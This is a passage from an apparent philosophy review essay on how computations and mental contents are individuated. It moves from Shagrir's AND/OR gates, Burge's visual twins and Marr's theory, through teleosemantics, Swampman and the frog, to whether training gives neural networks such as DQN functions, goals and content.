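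Egan's account of what differs between the set-ups is less convincing. She says that the gate receives high voltages in the first and low voltages in the second, but it receives both in each, depending on where the pressure is, and it follows the same four-row table throughout. The difference is in the wiring around it. If we include the wiring in the description, we can predict exactly when the arm will move, but we still can't determine whether to call the gate AND or OR. Someone who thinks the computation just is the pattern of voltages can accept this. That is harder for Egan, because she describes a computation by its mathematical function, and the pattern of voltages fits two functions. Shagrir argues that if her theory does not distinguish them, the mathematical function becomes a gloss as well.

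### Using what lies just outside the gate

Piccinini agrees with Shagrir that facts outside the gate help determine which function it computes, but he thinks they are facts about mechanisms. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, summarizes Piccinini's view that a computing system is a mechanism whose purpose is to turn inputs into outputs by a rule, in the way that a heart's purpose is to pump blood. The inputs and outputs have to be medium-independent, meaning that the rule depends only on differences between states and could apply to water pressure as well as to voltage. Tucker, in *Miscomputing Individualistically*, contrasts this with removing corks from wine bottles, which can be done in various ways but always involves corks and bottles.

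Piccinini works out which rule a mechanism is following by looking at what it is connected to nearby, such as a computer's keyboard and display or a brain's sense receptors and muscle fibres. This works fairly well for the simple gate, because the connections to the sensors and the motor distinguish the two set-ups, provided we count pressure and movement as 1. It can also work for the gate with three ranges. If only a high output moves the arm, low and medium have the same effect, and the gate computes AND.

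But suppose a medium output moves the arm a little and a high output moves it a lot. Then we have to decide whether a small movement counts as moving, which is the same question as whether a medium voltage counts as 1. We could count only movements that reach the apples on a table, but a small movement might reach the small apples. Shagrir concludes that nobody has yet shown how to stop this regress without bringing in content. His own answer faces a similar difficulty, though. If medium stands for small oranges and high for large ones, the two voltages share a content only if the content is *orange* and size isn't part of it.

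Shagrir adds a case in which medium and high outputs both stand for oranges and low outputs stand for apples, but only a high output moves the arm. Grouping the outputs by what they stand for gives OR, while grouping them by whether they move the arm gives AND. He says we need OR to explain how the device tells apples from oranges. Whether the case is possible depends on what gives a state its content. If correlation is enough, a medium output could stand for oranges because oranges cause it. But if the state's role matters, a medium output is a poor candidate for meaning *orange*, because it has the same effect on the arm as a low one.

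### Using purposes and surroundings

Nir Fresco, Marc Artiga and Marty Wolf (2025), whom Shagrir cites among those who appeal to the environment, accept that Piccinini doesn't look far enough beyond the gate. They imagine a plankton with two light sensors. If both sensors receive bright light, it swims upward, and if neither receives any light, it drifts. Any other combination makes it swim sideways. This is the three-range gate again, with dim light as the medium input and swimming sideways as the medium output.

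They argue that the function the plankton's visual system computes depends on what the behaviour is for. Food may be plentiful near the surface, and swimming up may have helped the plankton's ancestors to eat. In that case the system computes AND, because the plankton swims up only when both sensors get bright light. Alternatively, the advantage may have come from getting away from competitors, which the plankton can do by swimming either up or sideways. In that case the system computes OR, because the plankton does one or the other whenever either sensor gets any light. If both behaviours were useful for these reasons, the system computes both functions. Investigators should start with the system itself and look to its surroundings only as far as they need to settle the question.

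The proposal gives a reason to stop at a particular point, which Piccinini's nearby connections do not. Whether a small movement counts as movement depends on what moving achieves. For the robot arm, the builder's purpose could play the role that natural selection plays for the plankton. If the builder installed the arm to knock obstacles out of the way, and a small movement is enough to do that, a medium output belongs with high. Fresco and his colleagues insist that this does not bring content back in, since hearts and wings have purposes but represent nothing. However, they leave aside the swapped labels of the simple gate, and usefulness does not obviously settle those. Whatever the arm is for, we can describe its success as both sides being touched or its failure as either side being untouched.

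The drawback is that what a gate computes can now depend on the past. Two plankton with the same bodies could compute different functions because different advantages explain why they have those bodies.

### Settling for a function that is neither AND nor OR

Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoid having to choose between AND and OR. As Fresco explains, Dewhurst thinks the table of voltages describes the computation. For the simple gate, that table has two kinds of input and the rule connecting them to the output, and nothing in it stands for true or false. It becomes a table for AND or OR only when someone interprets it. For the gate with three ranges, the computation is the full three-valued table, and both the AND table and the OR table follow from it.

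But on Dewhurst's version, almost no two devices compute the same thing. A gate that switches at 5 volts and one that switches at 5.1 have different tables, so two gates from one production line may compute different things. Coelho Mollo therefore ignores the particular voltages and groups all the inputs that a device responds to in the same way. A water-driven gate with two ranges of flow can then compute the same thing as an electrical one with two ranges of voltage. Fresco worries that this defines the groups by the behaviour under study, because we learn that 1.32 and 2.31 volts belong together only by seeing that the gate treats them alike.

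Shagrir raises a different objection: on Coelho Mollo's view, the device that adds with three ranges and the device that adds with two perform different computations, even while both are adding. Coelho Mollo accepts this because the device with three ranges can do more. But scientists often explain what a system does by naming a mathematical function, and on his view such an explanation would not identify the system's computation. Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism* also describes a gate whose voltages might implement one function while its temperatures implement another. Neither function would follow from the other, and there may be no deeper table from which both follow.

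Tucker, a mechanist, takes a similar view. He holds that a system's internal physical structure fixes its computation, so duplicates always compute the same thing. A component can distinguish three ranges even if the device containing it distinguishes only two. On his view, the gate computes a three-valued function whether or not the arm ignores the difference between low and medium. Purposes determine only what a system *should* compute. If the builder wanted an ordinary AND gate but made one that responds differently to medium voltages, the gate still computes the three-valued function, which may be the wrong one. Tucker assumes that the content of a thought can still depend on the thinker's surroundings, so his account is the clearest in this debate of how one computation could carry different contents.

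Colin Klein's answer is in the title of his *Analysis* article, "Computational Individuation: Isomorphism, Not Indeterminacy". Two structures are isomorphic if renaming the parts of one turns it into the other. Shagrir counts Klein among those who deny that interpreting a gate's states as 1 or 0 belongs to a computational theory. This view is appealing for the simple gate because its AND and OR tables differ only in the names of the two voltages, so they may be one description written twice. *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (2022) compares AND and OR to the two square roots of −1, *i* and −*i*. Swapping these throughout algebra leaves every true equation true, yet few people conclude that algebra has rival interpretations.

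The claim that the readings are isomorphic works well for swapped labels, but we need another answer for the gate with three ranges, where the readings group the voltages differently. Its AND and OR tables are isomorphic, but renaming cannot turn a low and a medium input from two 0s into a 0 and a 1. The companion gate's XOR and OR tables aren't even isomorphic. XOR gives 1 for two of the four input pairs and OR gives 1 for three, and swapping 0 and 1 turns OR into AND, which gives 1 for only one. Shagrir also describes a gate that computes AND whichever way we group medium. When both its inputs are medium, they count as two 0s on one grouping and two 1s on the other.

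### When two computations are identical

Philosophers can agree about every voltage in these gates and still disagree about whether two of them perform the same computation. If two gates from the same batch are connected to arms in Shagrir's two ways, Tucker and Coelho Mollo count their computations as the same, while Shagrir counts them as different. Shagrir and Coelho Mollo also disagree about two adders built with different numbers of voltage ranges, which perform the same computation according to Shagrir but not Coelho Mollo. For Curtis-Trudel, a system has a single computational identity once we fix a scheme for labelling its states, and may have a different one under another scheme. The claim that two computations are identical is therefore incomplete until we specify which differences between states count.

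When comparing duplicates, it is safest to count every difference that affects what the system does next. If two gates have matching tables at that level of detail, they also match under every coarser grouping of the voltages, because any grouping that works for one works for the other. Both gates can then serve as either AND or OR, so we can ask whether their contents differ without first deciding which function is the real one.

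Copies of a trained network perform identical computations if they have the same weights and run the same arithmetic. A researcher who reports that part of the network computes AND is also interpreting its activations. A unit's activation can take many values, so the researcher has to decide where 0 ends and 1 begins, and perhaps which end of the scale to call 1. Experiments on small networks confirm that the same network may fit other descriptions. Even a quantity that looks like a reward to be maximized could be a loss to be minimized, with the sign reversed.

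This affects whether a researcher can first work out what a network computes and then use the result as evidence of what it represents. On Shagrir's view that is circular, because choosing between AND and OR already assumes something about content. On Piccinini's view, or that of Fresco and his colleagues, the researcher can avoid this circularity, but only by looking at what the network is connected to or what its behaviour is for. Coelho Mollo and Tucker allow the researcher to settle the computation from inside the network, but the result is a table of states and transitions in which nothing is true or false yet.

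## One visual module placed in two environments

In 1975 Hilary Putnam described Twin Earth, a planet identical to Earth except that its rain and lakes consist of XYZ, a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the story in 1750, before anyone knew that water is H₂O. Oscar, on Earth, and his exact duplicate, Twin Oscar, both say "Water is wet". Putnam argued that Oscar's word refers to H₂O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ, the only such liquid Twin Oscar has encountered. So nothing inside the two men settles what their word refers to. (Human bodies are mostly water, so the twins could not be exact duplicates, but Putnam's other examples, such as aluminium and molybdenum, avoid this problem.) Other philosophers extended the conclusion from words to thoughts, arguing that Oscar believes that water is wet but Twin Oscar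 does not.

Both men use a public language, but Tyler Burge used a computational theory in 1986 to argue that the content of simpler states, such as those of an eye, also depends on surroundings. This matters because a defender of purely internal content might hope to exempt such states.

### Small shadows and small cracks

Suppose small shadows regularly put Nora's visual system into a certain state, S. Now and then a small crack also causes S, and she mistakes the crack for a shadow. Burge asks us to imagine another world, where cracks regularly cause S and shadows of that size never do. This world might always be overcast, so that nothing casts a sharp shadow, and have hairline cracks covering its surfaces. By an enormous coincidence, the light reaching Twin Nora's eyes there has always matched the light reaching Nora's, so their eyes and brains have gone through the same physical changes.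 Burge concludes that S represents a shadow in Nora and a crack in Twin Nora.

He wanted to show that scientists, as well as ordinary speakers, would distinguish the two. His example was the theory in David Marr's *Vision* (1982), which explains how the visual system works out the three-dimensional shapes of objects from flat images on the retina. An early stage finds sharp changes in brightness by computing ∇²*G* ∗ *I*. Here *I* is the light intensity at each point of the image, *G* is a bell-shaped function that blurs the image, and ∇² adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. The result changes sign wherever the brightness changes sharply, and Marr called these places zero-crossings.

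A simplified version, with one row of points and no blurring, adds the values of a point's two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own value. The intensities 20, 20, 10, 20, 20 give −10, 20 and −10 for the three middle points. The changes of sign mark the borders of the dark spot. The arithmetic is the same whether a shadow or a crack made the spot dark.

Later stages represent the depth and slant of visible surfaces, and finally whole shapes. The image alone does not determine these, so the system has to rely on assumptions that hold in our world. For example, Shimon Ullman proposed that it treats a set of moving points as one rigid body whenever it can. He proved that, under this assumption, three views of four points not all in one plane are enough to recover their arrangement in space. The assumption usually works because most things are rigid.

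Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, sets out Burge's argument in seven steps. In plainer words:

1. Marr's theory describes visual states by what they represent.
2. What they represent depends on the things in the environment that normally cause them.
3. So if other things had normally caused them, they would have represented those things instead.
4. Other things could have caused exactly the same physical events in a person's eyes and nervous system.
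5. The person's visual states would then have had different contents, although her physical history was the same.
6. The theory sorts some visual states into kinds by their content.
7. So the theory sorts those states partly by the perceiver's surroundings.

Steps 2 to 5 are enough to show that computational duplicates can differ in content. The other steps concern what psychologists should count as the same kind of state, and someone could reject them and still agree that S means different things in the two worlds.

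Fodor objected to arguments of this kind on the grounds that surroundings cannot change a person's mind without changing her body. Burge replied that surroundings affect Nora only through the light that reaches her, but what we count her as seeing can still depend on where that light normally comes from. Egan rejects Burge's conclusion about Marr but agrees with him here, and she gives an example. A company builds an answering machine for single people, with the message "I love you. Please leave a message." It then sells the same model to the Isle of View Hotel, where the same sounds give the hotel's name. The hotel does not change the machine's circuits, but its callers hear a different message.

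### The same component in sight and in hearing

In *Individualism and perceptual content* (1991), Martin Davies varied the rest of the creature instead of the outside world. A component of one creature's visual system, the "visex", works out the structure of a surface from small differences between the images in the two eyes. A physically identical component in another creature's auditory system, the "audex", works out some property of sounds. Davies argued from this case, like Burge, that psychologists do not sort states by internal structure alone. Egan draws the opposite conclusion in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* (1992). Swapping the two components would not change either creature's behavior or internal processes, so she holds that they perform the same computation.

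Davies's case is easier to believe than Burge's because it does not require two creatures to receive matching patterns of light throughout their lives. Egan thinks it plausible that each of our senses contains a copy of Marr's filter, since smoothing out a signal is useful in many tasks. Someone who studied only the component in Davies's case could not tell whether its output concerned surfaces or sounds, but could find out by tracing its connections to the eyes or ears, which are inside the creature. The same method would not show whether Nora and Twin Nora were representing shadows or cracks, because all their connections are alike too.

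### A property that covers both

Gabriel Segal rejected step 2 in 1989. He held that S has the same content in both worlds, some broader property that shadows and cracks share. He argued that what a visual state represents is limited by what the next stage of processing uses. When shadows and cracks produce S, the later stages of Nora's visual system treat them the same way, so we have no reason to include the difference in S's content.

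One drawback of this proposal is that it removes an error. Nora makes a mistake on Burge's description when a crack puts her into S, but on Segal's description S is correct, because a shadow-or-crack is there. Her visual system could still go wrong in other ways, for instance if pressure on the eyeball produced S when she was facing a blank wall. But if the crack leads her to believe that she is looking at a shadow, Segal has to place the mistake in the belief and not in what she sees.

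Egan uses a variant of the example to raise a further problem. A device called Visua responds to the edges of objects on Earth, while its duplicate responds to shadows on a planet where light behaves differently. We can invent a property, "edgedow", that covers both, but on a third planet something that is neither an edge nor a shadow may produce the same state, so edgedow is not a content that every duplicate shares. If we keep widening the property to cover every possible cause, it becomes an endless list. In her 1991 paper, Egan doubts that such a list could explain anything about later processing that a plain description of the pattern in the image could not. Segal's proposal therefore works better for a chosen pair of environments than as a general method.

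### Content as an explanation for a particular environment

Egan herself rejects step 1. Marr often writes about edges and surfaces, but she thinks we should separate his theory from the descriptions that help readers follow it. Similarly, James Clerk Maxwell pictured lines of electromagnetic force as liquid flowing through tubes, but the liquid was not part of the theory. Egan also points out that the "edges" and "bars" of Marr's early stages are features of the image. Marr warned that an individual edge or bar need not match anything in the scene, and he accepted the formula ∇²*G* as an adequate description of what the retina computes.

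Egan's main argument is about what would happen if someone whose vision works as Marr described moved to surroundings where, by Burge's reasoning, her visual states would have different contents. If those contents were part of Marr's theory, it would no longer be true of her, even though she would process images exactly as before. Egan finds this implausible because Marr set out to describe a mechanism that a person takes with her wherever she goes.

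Egan still thinks content is useful. She observes that if light travelled along curved paths, the device that computes depth from the differences between the eyes' images would produce the same numbers, but they would no longer give the depth of anything. Her gloss connects such numbers with the creature's surroundings, and the content it assigns is normally wide because the question is how the creature copes in its own environment. So Egan accepts that S can be about shadows in Nora and cracks in Twin Nora, but denies that this makes their computations different.

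But if content is a gloss, the difference between the twins depends partly on who is describing them. In Egan's story about Visua, a publisher wants a textbook that will sell on both planets, so the author writes that the device represents "edgedows". Readers on Earth dislike the new word and the appendices needed to explain it, and sales fall. The publisher goes back to separate descriptions, one using edges and the other shadows. Nothing about the device makes either wording wrong. Egan therefore holds that the content is to some extent indeterminate, and that there would be no single correct description even with a full record of both environments.

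### Whether the theory itself names the environment

Burge's defenders, among them Patricia Kitcher and Robert Van Gulick, deny that Marr's references to the world are only a teaching aid. Francescotti (1991), in *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*, finds three places where the theory refers to the environment. First, the theory is meant to explain how people detect the shapes of external objects, so those objects are part of the question it answers. Second, it relies on facts about those objects. For example, shadows, creases and surface boundaries each occupy a definite place, so when filters of several sizes detect a change of brightness at the same point, the change usually has one physical cause. Third, Marr decided which representations to attribute to people partly by considering what they reliably detect. Burge inferred that if a species dealt successfully with different visible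 properties, the theory would attribute different representations to it, even if its physical mechanisms were the same as ours.

Francescotti replies that none of this commits Marr to externalism. Even a scientist who thought that mental states are brain states would have to list the conditions under which vision works, such as enough light and no electrodes in the visual cortex. Scientists can use a fact to find out about a state without making that fact part of what the state is, just as a naturalist can look for a beetle on the tree it feeds on without defining its species by that tree.

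This shows a gap in Burge's inference, but not that his conclusion is false. Egan's later account is also somewhat closer to his. It includes in the theory proper general facts, such as that sharp changes of brightness found at several scales usually correspond to something physical in the scene. She and Burge therefore agree that an explanation of successful sight has to mention the world. They still disagree about whether a visual state belongs to its kind because of what it represents. According to his interviewer Carlos Muñoz-Suárez, Burge holds that psychologists of perception had assumed his view all along without stating it. Egan thinks the answer depends on a theory's aims, since a theory that describes a mechanism can ignore surroundings but social psychology cannot.

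Burge later put less weight on the thought experiment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, since 2010 he has relied mainly on the general principle that the nature of states that represent the physical environment depends partly on causal relations between individuals and that environment. If he is right, the contents of Nora's visual states depend on her surroundings regardless of what Marr's theory is about.

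### The case for narrow content

Segal's proposal is one version of narrow content, the kind of content that exact duplicates share. One reason for wanting narrow content comes from how we ordinarily explain what people do. Brian Loar imagined finding a diary, from either Earth or Twin Earth, that contained the entry "No swimming today; the water is too rough." We understand why the writer stayed on shore without knowing which planet she lived on. If we insisted on one explanation that mentions water and another that mentions XYZ, we would miss what the two explanations have in common.

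Fodor argued that Oscar's and Twin Oscar's thoughts have the same causal powers, because powers should be compared under the same conditions. An astronaut on the Moon can lift a weight that someone on Earth cannot, but this does not make her stronger. Fodor compared the thoughts' difference in wide content to the difference between "H-particles" and "T-particles". Every particle in the universe is an H-particle while a certain dime lies heads up, and a T-particle while it lies tails up. Turning the dime over relabels every particle but does not change what any of them can do, so physicists have no use for the labels.

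Burge replied that scientists do sort things by their normal surroundings. A heart and an organ for pumping waste would be different organs even if a surgeon could successfully swap them. Egan thinks the only trouble with H-particles is that the label explains nothing. Whether wide content explains something is a question for working psychologists, and Fodor's comparison can't settle it in advance.

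A third argument concerns rationality. In Saul Kripke's example, Pierre grows up in France believing what he expresses as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London, picks up English from the people around him, and decides that "London is not pretty". He never realizes that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. His beliefs contradict each other in wide content, but he has not reasoned badly. If the beliefs differ in narrow content, we can describe how things seem to him without calling him irrational.

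### Putting narrow content into words

The main difficulty is saying what this shared content is. We might try "the clear liquid that fills the lakes around here is wet". Oscar and Twin Oscar can both think this, with "around here" picking out a different liquid for each. But the meanings of "liquid" and "lake" may also depend on the speaker's surroundings. Longer descriptions would contain more words of the same sort, and it isn't clear that we would ever reach a description whose words are all narrow.

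Fodor's solution in the 1980s was to treat narrow content as a function that takes an environment and gives a wide content. For S, the function gives *shadow* in Nora's world and *crack* in Twin Nora's. This is precise, but it does not specify what Nora takes to be in front of her, and no English phrase could express it, because English phrases have wide content. The function is also neither true nor false by itself. If Oscar and Twin Oscar both think "Lake Superior is full of water" and the lake is full of XYZ, Twin Oscar is right and Oscar is wrong, even though their thoughts have the same narrow content.

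Chalmers proposes a kind of narrow content that can be true or false. He starts from all the ways the world could be that reasoning alone can't rule out. The narrow content of a thought is the set of those possibilities that would make the thought true if they turned out to be actual. One possibility is that the lakes around us have held XYZ all along. If we discovered this, we would conclude that water is XYZ, not that the lakes contain no water, so that possibility makes "the lakes contain water" true. Oscar and Twin Oscar therefore share this kind of content. Stating it in full, though, would require sorting through possible worlds, and ordinary phrases would only approximate it.

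### The twins in the same room

If Twin Nora came to Nora's world and the two sat at matching tables, with the same small shadow on each, both would go into S. They would then do the same things, because S has the same effects in each of them. If Burge is right, Nora would see the shadow correctly and Twin Nora would mistake it for a crack, because of where she has lived until now. If Twin Nora stayed long enough, her state might come to represent shadows, and she would not notice the change.

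Being physically alike at one moment would not guarantee the same behaviour. Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, discusses Justin Fisher's example of creatures whose brains work only because cosmic rays strike them every hundredth of a second. For an instant, one of them could be physically identical to a creature that lives without such rays, even though one is driving and the other is playing the saxophone. Chalmers therefore suggests comparing twins whose internal states are also disposed to lead to one another in the same way. Nora and Twin Nora meet this condition in the shared room.

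The same holds if S guides an aim. Suppose each woman wants to touch the kind of thing that S represents. Nora is then trying to touch a shadow and Twin Nora a crack. The mark on the table is a shadow, so only Nora gets what she wanted. Their fingers still go to the same place, and if the smooth surface makes one of them look again, the other will too. To predict what either will do in that room, an observer needs to know how S affects her and what is on the table. Learning that S means *crack* in Twin Nora would not improve the prediction.

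## Duplicates with different histories: the frog, Swampman and copied networks

Nora and Twin Nora grew up in different places, so their histories and surroundings both differ, and their case can't be used to separate the effects of the two. If content depends on selection history, as teleosemantics holds, two duplicates produced by different processes could represent different things even if they had always had the same surroundings.

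### How selection could give a state its content

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because pumping helped their ancestors survive and breed, while the noise didn't help them. So pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping, which is why we can say it has failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents of these theories usually understand functions in terms of this kind of history, and many think that learning, like evolution, can give something a function.

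Functions help explain error. Suppose someone glimpses paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If a mental state represented whatever caused it, this state would represent cats or blown paper, and the person would have made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. On a teleosemantic theory, the state has the function of responding to cats, and it can fail at this as a heart can fail at pumping.

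### What the frog's detector is about

A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. It will snap at a dangled scrap of meat but starve among insects that keep still. A state of its visual system, F, triggers the snap. In the frog's natural habitat most small, dark, moving things are food, so F might represent food, or it might represent something small, dark and moving. The frog is mistaken about a lead pellet rolled past it only if F represents food.

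Ruth Millikan starts from the frog's prey-catching system, which is the part of the frog that uses F. Frogs still have this system because it fed their ancestors, which it did only when there was food where the frog snapped. Millikan concludes that F means *frog food*, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it as food.

Karen Neander starts from the visual system that produces F. Selection can favour a system for responding to something only if the system responds to it, and a frog's eye cannot detect nutrients. Selection favoured visual systems that went into F when something small, dark and moving passed by, so F means *small, dark, moving thing*. The frog therefore sees the pellet correctly, even though the pellet is bad food. Neander's account still allows for error, because a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

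Critics say that Millikan's method makes contents too specific. A frog doesn't benefit from an infected fly, or from a healthy one if a crow is nearby, so F might have to mean *uninfected food with no crow about*. *How Frogs See the World* tests Millikan's answer against the best scientific explanations of frog behaviour, and concludes that F's content should include being small, dark and moving, which she leaves out, and should not include being food. Neander's account is narrower, applying to perception, where the thing represented can cause the state. It needs supplementing for thoughts about tomorrow, because future events can't cause present thoughts.

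Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how much the choice matters for what a creature wants. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that red things cause. They enjoy B, so each morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Neander's account, B represents red. On Millikan's, it represents something like *fewer snorf this way*, and she accepts this result. Pietroski objects that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk over to it. They might never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one.

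Fodor doubted that natural selection could settle whether the frog's signal represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If the two always occurred together in the frog's habitat, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart's pumping and thumping also always occur together, but only the pumping helped animals survive.

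That reply does not settle the frog's case, because both properties helped. The prey's size and movement set off the snap, and its nutrients kept the frog alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the comparable example of a gene that changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope's blood takes up more oxygen, so it can graze on higher ground, eat better and have more young. Every step in this causal history helps to explain why the gene spread, so a theorist who wants one content needs a further principle for choosing one step. Millikan and Neander use different principles. Dennett and David Papineau think that there may be no single correct content for a creature as simple as a frog, in which case the question has no determinate answer.

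### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody notices a difference, but Davidson wrote that the replica can't recognise his friends or anything else, "since it never cognized anything in the first place".

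Millikan had told a similar story in 1984. She explains in *On Swampkinds* (1996) that Davidson was concerned with Swampman's missing personal past, while she was more concerned with his missing evolutionary past. Because Swampman has no evolutionary past, no part of him has a function, so on her theory none of his states has content that could be true or false. Many philosophers find this absurd. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which the author's colleagues gave this case as their main reason for not adopting teleosemantics.

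Millikan accepts the result. She remarks that if Swampman's brain would make good soup, making soup is as much its function as thinking. She adds that psychologists' findings about a few people apply to others because humans share ancestry, whereas Swampman resembles them by accident. Fred Dretske defended the same conclusion by imagining a storm in a junkyard that assembles a replica of his old Tercel, except that the fuel gauge's needle does not move with the fuel level. Nobody made the gauge to measure anything, so we would be wrong to call it broken.

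The conclusion about the car is easier to accept than the one about Swampman because nobody thinks a car is conscious. Many philosophers hold that a duplicate brain would have the same experiences. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something red is in front of him, which sounds like a state with content. Dretske replied that consciousness depends on content, and that Swampman therefore has neither.

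Nicholas Shea takes a less drastic position, which Landau and Keren recommend for artificial systems in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026). Shea agrees that Swampman has no settled contents at first, but holds that he begins to acquire them as he learns from feedback. In one of Shea's examples, lightning produces two monkeys. One reaches for grapes and gets them, while the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first, neither is doing better or worse than it should. After a while, reaching for grapes has fed the first monkey and helped maintain the habit, so a later miss counts as a failure.

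Other philosophers reject the historical requirement altogether. Suppose we send Davidson to one laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Each laboratory could map its subject's brain, model how he remembers a route, and predict what he will do next. The models would work equally well. If explanations that mention representations succeed without the history, then the history does not seem to be part of what they explain.

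This argument is strong for prediction. A defender of teleosemantics can answer that the scientists also sort what Swampman does into successes and mistakes, and that they can learn from his present organisation only what he usually does. The monkey that misses every grape behaves as regularly as the one that gets them. The dispute is therefore about whether scientists need a standard of correctness beyond regular patterns of behaviour.

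### What training does for a network

Training resembles natural selection in that it preserves weights with the right effects and modifies the others. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that any such process can give functions to parts of a network. If a pattern of activation persists because it helps the network to label pandas correctly, helping to label pandas is its function. But something can have a function without having a goal, as a heart does. Butlin thinks whole systems get goals only from a particular kind of training.

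His examples are AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and DQN, which learned to play Atari games at a human level a few years later. AlexNet's developers used supervised learning. For each photograph, they compared the network's output with the correct label and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. The output had no effect on which photograph came next. DQN learned by reinforcement. After each move, it received the change in the game score as a reward, which didn't specify the correct move. Each move also affected the situation DQN faced next.

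DQN estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each move it shifts its estimate in the direction of this error:

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the new state, *a*′ is the best action there, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose opening a door earns 10 points and ends the game, but the player first needs a key that earns nothing. In this example, γ is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and each update removes the whole error. The first time the system opens the door, the error is 10 + 0 − 0, so its estimate for opening the door becomes 10. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so its estimate for that action becomes 9. From then on it picks up the key because this makes it possible to open the door later.

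According to Butlin, a system has goals if and only if it learned to produce its outputs through a process that is sensitive to the later effects of those outputs. He considers a second network trained by supervised learning to reproduce a record of the move DQN makes in every situation. Butlin denies that this network would have goals, because its training would compare each move with the recorded one and ignore the move's later effects.

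Butlin's mimic only has to match DQN's behaviour. But he says that being an agent depends on a system's history as well as its current dispositions, so his verdict should be the same even if the mimic happened to have DQN's exact weights. One computational duplicate would then have a goal and the other would have none. That is a bigger difference than between the chess and war programs or between Nora and Twin Nora. In those cases both duplicates can have a target, and only its content is in question.

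However, Butlin uses "goal" to mean the standard by which a system's outputs count as better or worse, which he distinguishes from a person having a goal in mind. Some reinforcement learning methods meet his condition even though the system never represents which states its actions lead to. Conversely, the mimic might contain an internal state that represents the door and steers the mimic towards it. A researcher who found such a state could attribute a goal to the mimic, whatever its history, if having a goal means having a state with content that guides action.

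Butlin denies goals to a language model that has only learned to predict the next word, because its predictions during training do not change the text it receives next. He notes that developers sometimes add reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. A reward can then depend on a whole sequence of words, so the model might meet his condition for having goals. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) makes a related point about content. Prediction training favours probable continuations even when they are false, whereas fine-tuning tends to remove false or incoherent answers because they are false or incoherent. The two stages may therefore give different functions to states of the same model.

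### Doubts about training as a source of content

A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, questions whether an AI system's functions come from its training history. AI systems are artifacts, so their functions may come from the people who design, deploy and use them. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, even if its developers trained it only to predict words. The abstract calls this a deployment function.

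In the abstract, the author argues that a part of a network can have a function even if the engineers do not know what it does, and so can hardly have intended it. The example is Roman concrete, which resists seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates. The Romans did not know about the plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function because it contributed to what the Romans wanted the concrete for. On this view, a unit's function is whatever it does that contributes to the purpose of the whole network. The author argues that this suits researchers who study networks' internals, since they usually want to predict and repair faults in the system's present use.

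*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that selection can give a state content only if other parts of the system already use that state in an organised way. If so, teleosemantics explains what a representation means once a system has representations, but not how the system came to have any. A network with random weights passes numbers from layer to layer without any such organisation. On this view, a teleosemantic account of trained networks would also have to explain when during training the numbers start to represent something.

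### Wolf or snow

In an invented example, a collection of 1,000 animal photographs includes 200 of wolves. All 200 show snow, and none of the others do. The wolf photographs are labelled 1 and the rest are labelled 0. Two teams train the same kind of network on this collection, with the same starting weights and the photographs in the same order. One team writes "wolf" next to the label 1 in its notes, and the other writes "snow". Training doesn't use these words, so the teams end up with identical networks, which label all 1,000 photographs correctly.

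New photographs can show what the networks respond to, which the perfect score does not. Suppose both networks output 0 for a wolf on grass and 1 for an empty snowfield. Both outputs are errors if 1 means *wolf*, but correct if it means *snow*.

During training, the output correlated with both wolves and snow, so by correlation alone it represented both. Neander's principle gives *snow* for both networks, because the output responds to snow. It might give something narrower, such as a patch of bright pixels, unless a further rule favours things in the scene over features of the image. Training history alone would not have given *snow*, since a network that detected wolves would have scored just as well, so the answer also depends on what the network detects.

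On Millikan's approach, we ask what had to be true for an output of 1 to succeed in training. The label had to be 1, and the reason it was 1 depends on how the label was produced. Suppose the wolf team's staff typed 1 whenever they saw a wolf, and the snow team's staff typed 1 whenever they saw snow. The two lists of labels are the same but have different causes, so a follower of Millikan could argue that training shaped one network to match wolves and the other to match snow. If both teams instead downloaded the labels from one archive and added the words later, this difference disappears, because everything that affected the weights was the same for both networks.

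Only the deployment account makes content depend directly on the teams' words and plans. If the wolf team uses its network to warn shepherds, an output of 1 has the function of indicating a wolf, and giving that output for an empty snowfield is an error. The same output from the snow team's network has the function of indicating snow. But on this account, an internal unit that responds to snow has the function of detecting snow in both networks, even though their outputs mean different things. In the wolf team's network, detecting snow helps warn the shepherds as long as wolves and snow appear together.

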